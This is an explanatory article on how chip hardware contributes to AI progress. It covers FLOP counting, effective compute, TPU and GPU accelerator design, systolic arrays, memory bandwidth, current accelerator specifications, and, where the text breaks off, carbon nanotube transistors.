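# Carbon nanotube chips, neural-network accelerators and how much hardware contributes to AI progress

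## What do chips have to do with machine intelligence?

Computer chips carry out the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence (AI). Each answer from a chatbot, and each step in building one, requires a very large number of multiplications and additions. Faster or cheaper chips let developers do more of this arithmetic, and more arithmetic has tended to produce better AI systems, so news reports often treat a new chip as a step towards machine intelligence. A chip's effect on AI also depends on how much money developers spend, how well their software uses the hardware, and how good their training methods are.

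### Transistors, chips and process nodes

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. Engineers wire a few transistors together to make simple circuits that combine ones and zeros by a fixed rule, then connect those circuits to make larger ones that add and multiply. A chip is a small, thin piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that carries the transistors and the wires between them. A modern processor has billions of transistors.

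Chipmakers have improved their products largely by fitting more transistors into the same area. They name each manufacturing generation, or process node, with a length such as 180 nm or 2 nm (a nanometre, or nm, is a billionth of a metre). A smaller number means a newer and denser process. The number once gave the length of the transistor's gate, but it no longer matches any physical feature. Between the 7 nm node of 2018 and the 2 nm node of 2025, the number fell by a factor of 3.5, while on the industry's roadmap the spacing between gates shrank only from 60 to 45 nanometres and the spacing of the finest wires from 40 to 20.

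### Why a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition

Most current AI systems are neural networks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of connected processing units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes.

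A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by the weight of that connection and adds up the products. A simple function then modifies the total, for example by replacing a negative value with zero. Every neuron in a layer has its own weight for every input, so the weights form a table, or matrix, with one row per neuron and one column per input. When the computer processes many words or images at once, the inputs also form a matrix, and the computer multiplies the two matrices together. Austin, Douglas and colleagues call a deep-learning model "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications" in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025).

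*Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) attributes 99.8% of the arithmetic in training one layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, to matrix-type operations. On an ordinary processor, such operations took 99% of the time needed to run an image-recognition model, according to *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design* (2026). In the BERT layer, which ran on faster hardware, they took only 61% of the time despite making up nearly all of the arithmetic. Many of the remaining operations involve little arithmetic but move a lot of data, which is slow (engineers call this limit the memory wall).

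A computer's central processing unit (CPU) handles a wide variety of complicated tasks, a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does simpler operations, but a great many at once, which suits the multiplication of large tables of numbers. According to Young (2026), in *What are AI chips, and what's so special about Nvidia's?*, the best AI GPUs perform more than a quadrillion (a million billion) operations per second. Chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly are called accelerators, and the best known are GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

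### Counting the operations

The usual unit for this arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three inputs, 2, 1 and 3. If the first neuron's weights are 1, 4 and 2, its total is 2×1 + 1×4 + 3×2 = 12, which takes three multiplications and two additions. The other neuron needs the same number, so the layer takes ten operations. In *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI counts 2 × N × M FLOP for a layer from N neurons to M neurons, which gives twelve here. The count is higher because the rule pairs every multiplication with an addition, as if each running total started from zero.

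The difference hardly matters in large layers. The original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, has layers that go from 1,024 inputs to 4,096 neurons. Such a layer takes about 8.4 million FLOP per token (a word or part of one), and the exact count is only 4,096 lower. The H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the arithmetic for one token would take less than nine billionths of a second if all the numbers were already in place.

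Published operation counts sometimes differ by a factor of two because of how the operations are counted. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI counts them as two, as do most chip specifications.

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. For each token in the training data, the computer first runs the network forwards to get an output, which takes about two FLOP per weight. It then works backwards through the layers to find out how to change each weight, which takes about four more. A common rule of thumb is therefore that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, where the parameters are mainly the weights. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives this in full. Epoch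 AI estimates, by counting operations, that the original transformer took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP to train. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, which is more than ten million times as much.

Inference means running a trained model to get answers. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Developers pay for training once, but for inference every time someone uses the model. So-called reasoning systems raise the cost of inference because they generate long intermediate steps before they answer.

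Energy use matters as well as speed. Chip designers often measure efficiency in TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second for each watt of power. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip with 1 TOPS/W does a trillion operations per joule. The H100's rated speed and its rated power of 700 watts give about 1.4 TOPS/W. A complete server with eight of these GPUs draws 10.2 kilowatts, which lowers the figure to about 0.8. These figures are calculated from specification sheets, and real workloads run slower than the rated speed. Comparisons in TOPS/W also mean little unless both chips work at the same precision. Google's TPU v5e, for instance, has twice the rated speed on 8-bit whole numbers that it has on 16-bit floating-point numbers.

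### From dollars to effective compute

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how spending turns into a better model in two conversions. Hardware price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, determines how much computing a budget pays for. Algorithmic efficiency, the performance that a training method gets from a given amount of compute, determines how good a model that computing produces. Real training runs also use only part of a chip's rated speed. Putting these together gives a product of four factors:

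effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × share of the chip's speed that is used × algorithmic efficiency

Operations per dollar is price-performance multiplied by the time the hardware runs. Training compute, in FLOP, is the money multiplied by the operations per dollar and the share of speed. Algorithmic efficiency is a number that equals 1 on a chosen starting date and rises as methods improve. Effective compute is therefore the training compute that the older methods would have needed for the same performance, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the example that if new methods each year reach the same performance with half the compute, effective compute doubles every year, even if nobody buys a new chip.

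Suppose a developer spends $10 million, each dollar buys 10^18 operations at the chip's rated speed, and the training run runs at 40% of that speed. Training compute is then 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If methods are three times as efficient as they were on the starting date, effective compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A new chip can raise effective compute by performing more operations per dollar. If it performs twice as many, effective compute in the example doubles to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Doubling the budget or the efficiency of training methods would have the same effect. A chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much to buy and run leaves effective compute unchanged. Savings on power and cooling count because they lower the cost of each operation.

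A new chip can also change the share of its peak speed that developers can use. Epoch AI puts this share at about 30–50% for large training runs. Chips lose time while they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some work does not divide evenly among many processors. If a new chip computes twice as fast but its memory is no faster, the share may fall, and a drop from 40% to 20% would cancel the gain.

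The price of training an image classifier gives a rough check on the formula. According to Pilz and colleagues, reaching 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200 times. Over those four years, the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, a factor of four, and the compute needed for that accuracy halved about every nine months, a factor of about 40. Multiplying the two gives 160, which is reasonably close to the actual fall given how approximate both rates are.

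Growth in computing power often comes from both better chips and more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by the chip company Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. On these figures, the average chip was only about 1.2 times as powerful as before. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending.

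The formula's factors are not fully independent, because some gains need changes in both hardware and software. For example, chips have become much faster by working with shorter numbers, but this helps only if a model still trains well at lower precision. Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure, since its value depends on which performance test researchers choose. The formula also covers only training. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computing when the model is used.

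### Three kinds of claim

Reports about new chips often run together three different claims:

- A device claim: a new transistor, memory cell or circuit works in a laboratory. The evidence is a measurement of the device, or sometimes only a simulation.
- A computing-power claim: AI developers can do more operations than before. The evidence is the number of chips in use, their speed and their cost.
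- A capability claim: AI systems can do things that they could not do before. The evidence comes from testing the systems themselves.

A working device adds to computing power only if factories can make it in large numbers at a reasonable price and the wiring, memory and software around it can keep up. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) therefore recommends judging claims about a device together with models of the wiring and measurements of complete workloads. In the BERT layer, for example, if a new device did all the matrix operations instantly, the other 39% of the running time would remain, and the layer would run only about 2.6 times as fast.

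More computing power does not lead directly to new abilities. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, such as its accuracy in predicting the next word, from its capabilities, such as solving programming problems. Performance tends to improve smoothly as compute grows, but capabilities are harder to predict and may appear suddenly. Bengio and colleagues add that the smooth improvement is an observed pattern that may not hold at larger scales, and that it applies to technical measures of performance, not to usefulness. They cite GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although it had improved about as much as the pattern implied. Companies also spend most of their computing budget on research and development, so a new data centre does not necessarily mean a larger training run.

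Models can also improve without a matching increase in training compute. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored higher on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions.

The main question is how much new devices contribute to what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. It attributed the growth to better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms, but left open whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

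People who argue that chips drive AI most often cite two cases. The first is carbon nanotube chips, whose transistors carry current through tiny cylinders of carbon atoms instead of silicon. These are still mostly a research technology. The second is accelerators such as GPUs and TPUs, which are already mass-produced. Some accelerators contain systolic arrays, which are grids of small arithmetic units that pass data to their neighbours in step.

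## How does a neural-network accelerator work?

Accelerators are fast because their designers give up the ability to run every kind of program well. Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of one step, the multiply–accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Software can also plan the order of these steps in advance. Designers can therefore leave out many circuits that an ordinary processor needs and fill the space with arithmetic units and memory.

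### Where the chip area and the energy go

A CPU must run programs in which each step may depend on the result of the previous one, and much of the chip exists to reduce the time such programs spend waiting. Caches keep copies of recently used data close to the arithmetic units. Other circuits predict which instruction will come next, or reorder instructions so that a slow one does not delay the rest. These circuits take up space and use power without doing any of the program's arithmetic.

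A GPU contains thousands of simpler arithmetic units, and groups of them carry out the same instruction on different numbers. The units in each group share control circuits, which leaves more of the chip for arithmetic. GPUs started out as add-on cards for video games, as Young explains, and programmers can still use them for many tasks besides AI.

Google's first TPU, which the company began using in its data centres in 2015, was much more specialised. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) describe it in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Memory for data took up 37% of the chip, arithmetic 30% and control only 2%, far less than in a CPU or GPU. The TPU had no caches, did not predict which instructions would come next or reorder them, and had only about a dozen instructions. It was much smaller than the K80, an Nvidia GPU of the time, but had 25 times as many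 multiply–accumulate units.

Google measured the TPU on six of its own applications, which represented 95% of the neural-network inference in its data centres. On average (geometric mean), one TPU chip was 14.5 times as fast as an Intel server CPU and 13.2 times as fast as a K80 GPU chip, though it was 60 times as fast as the GPU on one application and no faster on another. Whole TPU servers did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as GPU servers. The TPU's own designers made the comparison, and they ran the K80 without its faster "Boost" mode. They also left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips, which lacked the protection against memory errors that Google required.

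The first TPU could only run trained models, so Google bought GPUs for training. It reached full speed only with 8-bit whole numbers and fell to a quarter of that speed with 16-bit ones. It also used power inefficiently at low workloads, drawing 88% of its full power at 10% of its maximum workload.

Chips with a fixed purpose are expensive to develop, take a long time to design, and cannot be altered after manufacture to suit new AI models, according to *Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Engineers can reconfigure the circuits of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) after manufacture, but these chips have lower peak speeds.

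### A systolic array, cycle by cycle

Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it. The TPU's designers reduced the number of reads by using a systolic array, which is a grid of units called cells. According to *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017), each cell is little more than a multiply–accumulate circuit with some storage, so designers can pack cells more densely than a GPU's arithmetic units.

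A grid of four cells is enough to show how it works. Suppose two users each send two inputs to a layer with two neurons. The first user's inputs are 1 and 2, and the second user's are 3 and 4. One neuron has the weights 5 and 7, and the other has 6 and 8. As matrices, with rows separated by semicolons, the chip must multiply [1 2; 3 4] by [5 6; 7 8]. (Here each column of weights belongs to one neuron.)

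The chip loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right in each cycle, while running totals move one cell down. The first user's 1 enters the top row in cycle 1, and the second user's 3 follows in cycle 2. Each user's second input, 2 or 4, enters the bottom row one cycle after the first, so that it meets that user's running total coming from above.

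| Cycle | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The finished results, in bold, are 19 and 22 for the first user and 43 and 50 for the second. The array has done eight multiply-accumulates but fetched only eight numbers from memory, four inputs and four weights, using each twice. A processor that fetched both numbers for every multiplication would need sixteen reads, and more if it also kept the running totals in memory.

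The saving grows with the size of the grid. The first TPU had 256 rows and 256 columns, so it read each input once and used it in 256 multiplications. In each cycle, the array took in 256 new inputs and did 65,536 multiply–accumulates. The chip ran at 700 million cycles per second, and each multiply–accumulate counts as two operations, which gives its rated speed of 92 trillion operations per second. The layout also works with other kinds of transistor, and researchers have built a very small version from carbon nanotubes.

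In the example, half the cells are idle on average because the array takes time to fill and empty. But with 1,000 users, the same grid would need 1,002 cycles and be busy 99.8% of the time. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes the procedure for a grid of any size and notes that the TPU can keep feeding in new rows of inputs while the weights stay in place.

A bigger grid does not always help, because real matrices often do not fit it. Jouppi and colleagues modelled a version of the TPU with 512 rows and columns. One application used a 600 by 600 matrix, which the original grid processed in nine pieces, taking 18 microseconds (millionths of a second) in total. The larger grid needed only four pieces, but much of it did no useful work and each piece took four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

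GPUs now have matrix units too. Nvidia introduced its version, tensor cores, in 2017, and placed many small ones alongside the ordinary arithmetic units. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* describes them as working similarly to the TPU, except that the weights move through the grid along with the inputs. Current TPUs and GPUs both have special matrix hardware and keep most of a large model's weights in separate memory chips, so *Systolic Array Data Flows for Efficient Matrix Multiplication in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws too sharp a contrast for these chips when it treats systolic arrays as the feature that separates the two types.

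### Shorter numbers

Computers store a floating-point number as a sign, some digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible patterns of ones and zeros, an 8-bit format has 256, and a 4-bit format has only 16. The usual 4-bit format can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives. To work with so few values, software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each. If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, for example, a scale factor of 0.005 lets 6 represent it. The MXFP4 format uses one scale factor for every 32 numbers, and Nvidia's NVFP4 uses one for every 16.

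Shorter numbers need smaller circuits. According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take six times less energy and chip area than multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, and adding them can take 38 times less area. Shorter numbers also take up less memory, so the chip can fetch more of them in the same time. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives both reasons for adding 4-bit arithmetic to Google's TPU 8t, which doubles the speed of its matrix unit.

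How much speed a chip gains from using numbers with fewer bits depends on the chip. Nvidia rates Rubin, its newest GPU for data centres, at 4 petaFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit numbers and 35 with 4-bit numbers. (One petaFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second.) With the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations use, the rating is 0.033 petaFLOP/s, about a thousandth of the 4-bit speed. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rates its Trainium3 chip at the same speed for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so 4-bit numbers save memory but do not speed up the arithmetic.

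Rounding loses information, which harms training more than inference. Each training step changes a weight very slightly, and if the change is smaller than the gap between neighbouring values in the number format, rounding can erase it. Developers therefore often keep a more precise copy of the weights during training and use the short formats only for the multiplications.

Nvidia also gives a 4-bit inference speed of 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin, but this is a "sparse" figure. It includes operations that the chip can skip because some of the numbers are zero. The 35 petaFLOP/s figure is "dense", meaning the chip does every operation.

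### High-bandwidth memory

The first TPU kept its weights in ordinary memory chips on the same circuit board and could read 34 gigabytes (GB) per second from them. Wires across a circuit board take up a lot of room, which limits how many connections a chip can have to its memory.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets around this limit. Manufacturers stack several memory chips, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and mount the stack beside the processor in the same package. The connections to the processor are short and very fine, so there can be thousands of them. A stack of the current type, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections, compared with 64 for a typical memory module in a desktop computer.

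A Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM4, which together hold 288 GB. Nvidia currently specifies a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes (TB) per second, about 560 times that of the first TPU. At that bandwidth, each data connection carries about 9.4 billion bits per second.

Even Nvidia has had trouble getting memory as fast as it planned. Rubin's memory bandwidth was 22 TB per second at its launch in January 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*). By October, Nvidia had lowered its bandwidth figures for both the memory and the links between chips, according to Amir (2026) in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. HBM is also scarce. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, reported that the shortage had led Nvidia to test versions of its next GPU with much less memory. A month later, Wang (2026), in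 *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reported that Nvidia was moving from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight.

### The memory wall

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to use all the model's weights, or only some of them if it is a mixture-of-experts model. The weights of a large model do not fit in the small memories next to the arithmetic units, so the chip must read them from HBM for each token.

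Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, running on one Rubin GPU for a single user:

- Reading 70 GB at 19.2 TB per second takes 3.6 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, comes to 140 billion operations. At the 8-bit speed of 17.5 petaFLOP/s, this takes 0.008 milliseconds.

The chip can therefore generate at most about 274 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle 99.8% of the time. Making those units twice as fast would barely raise this rate, but doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double it.

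Serving many users together makes better use of the chip. After reading a weight, the chip can apply it to one token from each user in the group, called a batch, before moving on to the next weight. The amount of arithmetic grows with the size of the batch, but the chip still reads the 70 GB of weights only once per step. The following figures assume that the chip reaches its rated speeds and reads and calculates at the same time.

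| Users served together | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of arithmetic in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 274 | 274 | 0.2% |
| 32 | 274 | 8,800 | 7% |
| 456 | 274 | 125,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 125 | 125,000 | 100% |

Up to about 456 users, each extra user is nearly free. Beyond that number the arithmetic becomes the limit, and everyone's answers slow down.

In practice, the chip runs out of memory first. For each conversation, it must also store and reread a key–value cache, which holds some numbers for every earlier token and cannot be shared between users. A model with the layout of Meta's Llama 3 70B needs about 0.16 MB of cache per token if each number takes one byte, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up 1.6 GB. Once the weights are loaded, a Rubin GPU has room for about 130 such conversations. With all of them running, it must read about 283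 GB per step, which cuts the speed to about 68 tokens per second for each user. The chip then uses less than a tenth of its arithmetic capacity.

How long users will wait also limits batch size, because a larger batch can take longer to process. In 2017, one of Google's applications had to respond within 7 milliseconds. To meet this deadline, Google ran the K80 with batches of 16, at 37% of the speed it could reach with larger batches. The TPU could meet it with batches of 200, at 80% of its top speed.

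The same study measured how much the memory wall slowed the TPU. Averaged over the six applications, the chip's array was active in only 28% of cycles and waiting for weights in 43%. One application ran at 3.7 trillion operations per second, 4% of the rated speed. In the study's computer model of the chip, quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the applications about three times as fast on average, while quadrupling the clock rate had little effect.

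Some work avoids this limit. When a user sends a prompt, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together in a stage called prefill. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip uses each weight 1,000 times per read, so the arithmetic sets the speed even for one user. Training also reuses each weight many times per read because it processes text in large batches.

### Making thousands of chips work as one

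A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 GB, more than three times the memory of a Rubin GPU, so developers split it among several chips. One method gives each chip part of every weight matrix. Each chip multiplies the inputs by its own part, then the chips exchange partial results and add them up. During training, different groups of chips also work on different pieces of text, and the groups must regularly combine their changes to the weights.

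Splitting a model across chips can also speed it up, because the chips read their shares of the weights at the same time. If 72 Rubin GPUs divide the 70 GB model equally, each reads just under 1 GB per token, which takes about 0.05 milliseconds. But the chips may have to exchange results twice in every layer, or 160 times for a model with 80 layers. If each exchange takes two microseconds, together they take 0.32 milliseconds. That is more than six times as long as the reading, so the delay on a link can matter as much as its bandwidth.

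Links between chips are also slower than local memory. Rubin's links to other GPUs carry 3 TB per second, less than a sixth of its memory bandwidth. The links on Google's TPU 8i carry 2.4 TB per second, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, and Trainium3's carry about 2.2.

Manufacturers connect the chips in different ways. Nvidia joins 72 GPUs in one rack through switches so that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, they behave like a single accelerator. Amazon also uses switches, to connect 144 Trainium3 chips. Google arranges up to 9,600 TPU 8t chips in a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. Each chip links directly only to its neighbours, which suits training.

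Google chose another layout for running models, because mixture-of-experts models may need to send a token from any chip to any other. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that in a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message may have to cross 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 links. TPU 8i has more long-distance connections between groups of chips, which reduces the maximum to seven.

Even larger networks connect these systems to one another. Google's network can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, which the company says have a combined speed of over 1,700 exaFLOP/s (1.7 million petaFLOP/s). This figure is the number of chips multiplied by the peak 4-bit speed of each.

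### From the first TPU to the accelerators of late 2026

Google started its TPU project after a 2013 forecast that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company's data centres would have to double in size, which would be very expensive with ordinary CPUs. Engineers designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months. The six applications in the 2017 paper had between 5 million and 100 million weights each, so the 70-billion-weight model in the example above is 700 times the size of the largest.

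Today's leading accelerators can train models as well as run them. The table gives the manufacturers' peak specifications for single chips. The figures for Trainium3 and Ascend 950DT are the totals for complete systems divided by the number of chips.

| Accelerator | Memory | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
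| Google TPU, first generation (2015) | 8 GB | 0.034 | – | 0.092 (whole numbers) | 0.023 (whole numbers) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 | 35 (NVFP4, dense) | 17.5 (FP8, dense) | 4 (FP16, dense) |
| Google TPU 8t | 216 GB | 6.5 | 12.6 (FP4) | not given | not given |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 | 10.1 (FP4) | not given | not given |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 | 2.5 (MXFP4) | 2.5 (MXFP8, dense) | 0.67 (FP16) |
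| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 96 GB | 4.0 | 1.8 (MXFP4) | 0.92 (FP8) | 0.49 (FP16) |

Some of these chips are easier to get than others. Nvidia lists Rubin as available and is still increasing production. Customers can already rent Trainium3. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists TPU 8t and 8i as "coming soon", and the newest TPU on general sale is the previous generation, Ironwood. Huawei planned the Ascend 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

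Published figures for the Huawei chip differ. Huawei's specification for its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a cabinet of 64 chips, works out at 1.8 petaFLOP/s per chip with 4-bit numbers. A smaller Huawei server with eight of the chips comes to 1.56 per chip. Lockwood, in *Ascend 910*, gives 2.0 for the best version and explains that Huawei sells the chip with 36, 32 or 28 working cores. The three speeds are proportional to these core counts.

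Rubin's speed advantage over the Ascend 950DT depends on the task. Its rated speed with 8-bit numbers is 19 times as high, which matters for training and for processing long prompts. Its memory bandwidth is only about five times as high. Bandwidth limits speed when a chip generates tokens for a few users, so Rubin's advantage there would be closer to fivefold.

Companies can make up for slower chips by using more of them, but this uses more electricity. Huawei says its system of 1,024 chips reaches up to 1,000 petaFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, while one Nvidia rack with 72 Rubin GPUs is rated at 1,260. Huawei's cabinet of 64 chips uses about 100 kilowatts, or roughly 0.6 TOPS/W. Nvidia's figures for a planned 100-megawatt data centre give about 7 TOPS/W at the same precision.

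Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027. Amazon is aiming for ten times the computing speed of Trainium3 but only five times the memory bandwidth, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from Amazon's annual conference. If both chips use the same number format, Trainium4 would have to serve about twice as many users at once as Trainium3 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

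### Chips designed for inference

Prefill needs fast arithmetic and token generation needs fast memory, so several companies now make different chips for the two stages. Huawei puts the same processor into two products. Epoch AI describes the Ascend 950PR as a chip for prefill, with cheaper memory that delivers 1.6 TB per second, while the 950DT's memory delivers 4 TB per second. Google's TPU 8i has slower 4-bit arithmetic than the 8t but about 1.3 times the memory bandwidth. It also has three times as much on-chip memory, 384 megabytes, to keep more of the key–value cache close to the arithmetic units.

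Other designs generate tokens mainly from on-chip memory called SRAM. It is much faster than HBM but takes far more space per bit, since each bit normally needs six transistors. Nvidia's Groq 3, an inference chip that works alongside Rubin GPUs, has about 500 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at about 80 TB per second, according to Hashrate Index's *Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*. The chip has four times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU but less than a five-hundredth of the memory. The 70 GB model would need about 140 of these chips for its weights alone, and they would depend heavily on fast links between them.

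Amazon announced a similar design, Trainium3SR, on 1 December 2026. A Trainium3 chip handles prefill, and a separate SRAM chip generates the tokens (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon says its language model Ergo produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the added chip. These figures measure speed; the cost per token also depends on how many chips the system needs and how many users it can serve at once.

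## Why build transistors from carbon nanotubes, and what makes it hard?

The accelerators described so far all use silicon transistors. As chipmakers shorten these transistors, more current leaks through them when they are off. Thinner silicon leaks less but also conducts less well. A carbon nanotube is thinner than the silicon in any current chip and still conducts very well, so researchers have been trying since the late 1990s to make transistors from nanotubes. In these transistors (CNFETs), the nanotubes form the channel, the part that carries the current.

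### Why some nanotubes are metallic

A carbon nanotube has the structure of a sheet of graphene rolled into a cylinder. Graphene is a single layer of carbon atoms arranged in hexagons, like chicken wire. The tubes in transistors are usually 1 to 2 nm across. Manufacturers grow them from a carbon-containing gas on tiny metal particles, at 500 to 1,200 °C.

A sheet of graphene can be rolled up in many ways that join the hexagons neatly. Physicists label each way with two whole numbers, n and m, which count the steps along two directions in the sheet that lead once around the tube. An electron behaves as a wave, and the wave has to fit around the tube a whole number of times. In graphene, electrons can carry current without extra energy only if they have certain wavelengths. If one of these waves fits around the tube, the tube conducts like a metal. Otherwise, the tube is a semiconductor, and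 its electrons need extra energy, called the bandgap, to carry current.

A tube is metallic when n − m is a multiple of three (Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues, *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era*, 2025), so a (10, 10) tube is metallic and a (13, 0) tube is semiconducting. About a third of all combinations meet this condition, so about a third of the tubes in an uncontrolled batch are metallic.

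Only semiconducting tubes are useful as switches, because a gate cannot turn off a metallic one. Narrower semiconducting tubes have larger bandgaps. A (13, 0) tube is 1.02 nm across and has a bandgap of 0.75 electronvolts, compared with 1.12 for silicon. Bharadwaj and colleagues recommend diameters of 0.9 to 1.3 nm for logic circuits. Tubes wider than this leak too much current, and getting current from a metal contact into narrower tubes is harder.

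### How a thin channel helps the gate

A transistor's gate controls the current with an electric field that weakens with distance, so in a thick channel, current can leak along the side farthest from the gate. Short channels make this worse because the voltage at the end of the channel also affects the current. Chipmakers therefore shape silicon into thin fins and sheets. But below a thickness of about 5 nm, charge moves through silicon much less easily, according to *Low‐κ Extension Doping for High‐Performance Carbon Nanotube Transistors* (Chiu, Chou et al., 2025). A carbon nanotube is about 1 nm thick, so no part of the channel is far from the gate.

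Electrons also move through a nanotube with few collisions. In silicon, atomic vibrations can knock an electron in any direction, but in a nanotube the electron can only continue forwards or turn back, and most vibrations are too weak to turn it back. At low voltages, an electron in a clean tube travels more than a micrometre (1,000 nm) between collisions, much longer than the channel of a modern transistor.

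Engineers measure the gate's control by the voltage needed to change the current tenfold while the transistor is nearly off. For ordinary transistors at room temperature, the minimum is about 60 millivolts. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite a 2017 nanotube transistor with a gate only 5 nm long that needed 73 millivolts. Good control lets a chip run at a lower voltage, and halving the voltage cuts the energy of each switching operation to about a quarter.

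### The projected tenfold gain

The energy–delay product is the energy per operation multiplied by the time per operation, so lower is better. Designers use it because they can often save energy by running a circuit more slowly. If a circuit uses half the energy but takes twice as long, its energy–delay product stays the same.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a 16-bit microprocessor from nanotubes in 2019. Their paper, *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau and colleagues, 2019), projected that nanotube circuits would improve on silicon's energy efficiency by an order of magnitude. One of the main sources for this projection is *Understanding Energy Efficiency Benefits of Carbon Nanotube Field-Effect Transistors for Digital VLSI* (Hills, Bardon and colleagues, 2018), which modelled processor cores with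 millions of transistors. In the model, nanotube circuits ran about three times as fast as silicon ones and used about a third of the energy, so their energy–delay product was nine times better, but the gain in TOPS/W would be only threefold.

The 2018 study included the effects of wiring and held both technologies to the same limits on leakage and on power per unit of chip area. However, it assumed a transistor that nobody could yet mass-produce. *CACTI-CNFET* (Miwa, Sekikawa and colleagues, 2025) lists the transistor's main features. The tubes are 2 nm apart, so each micrometre of width holds 500 of them side by side. The gate is 10 nm long, the metal contacts are 15 nm long, and the supply voltage is 0.375 volts.

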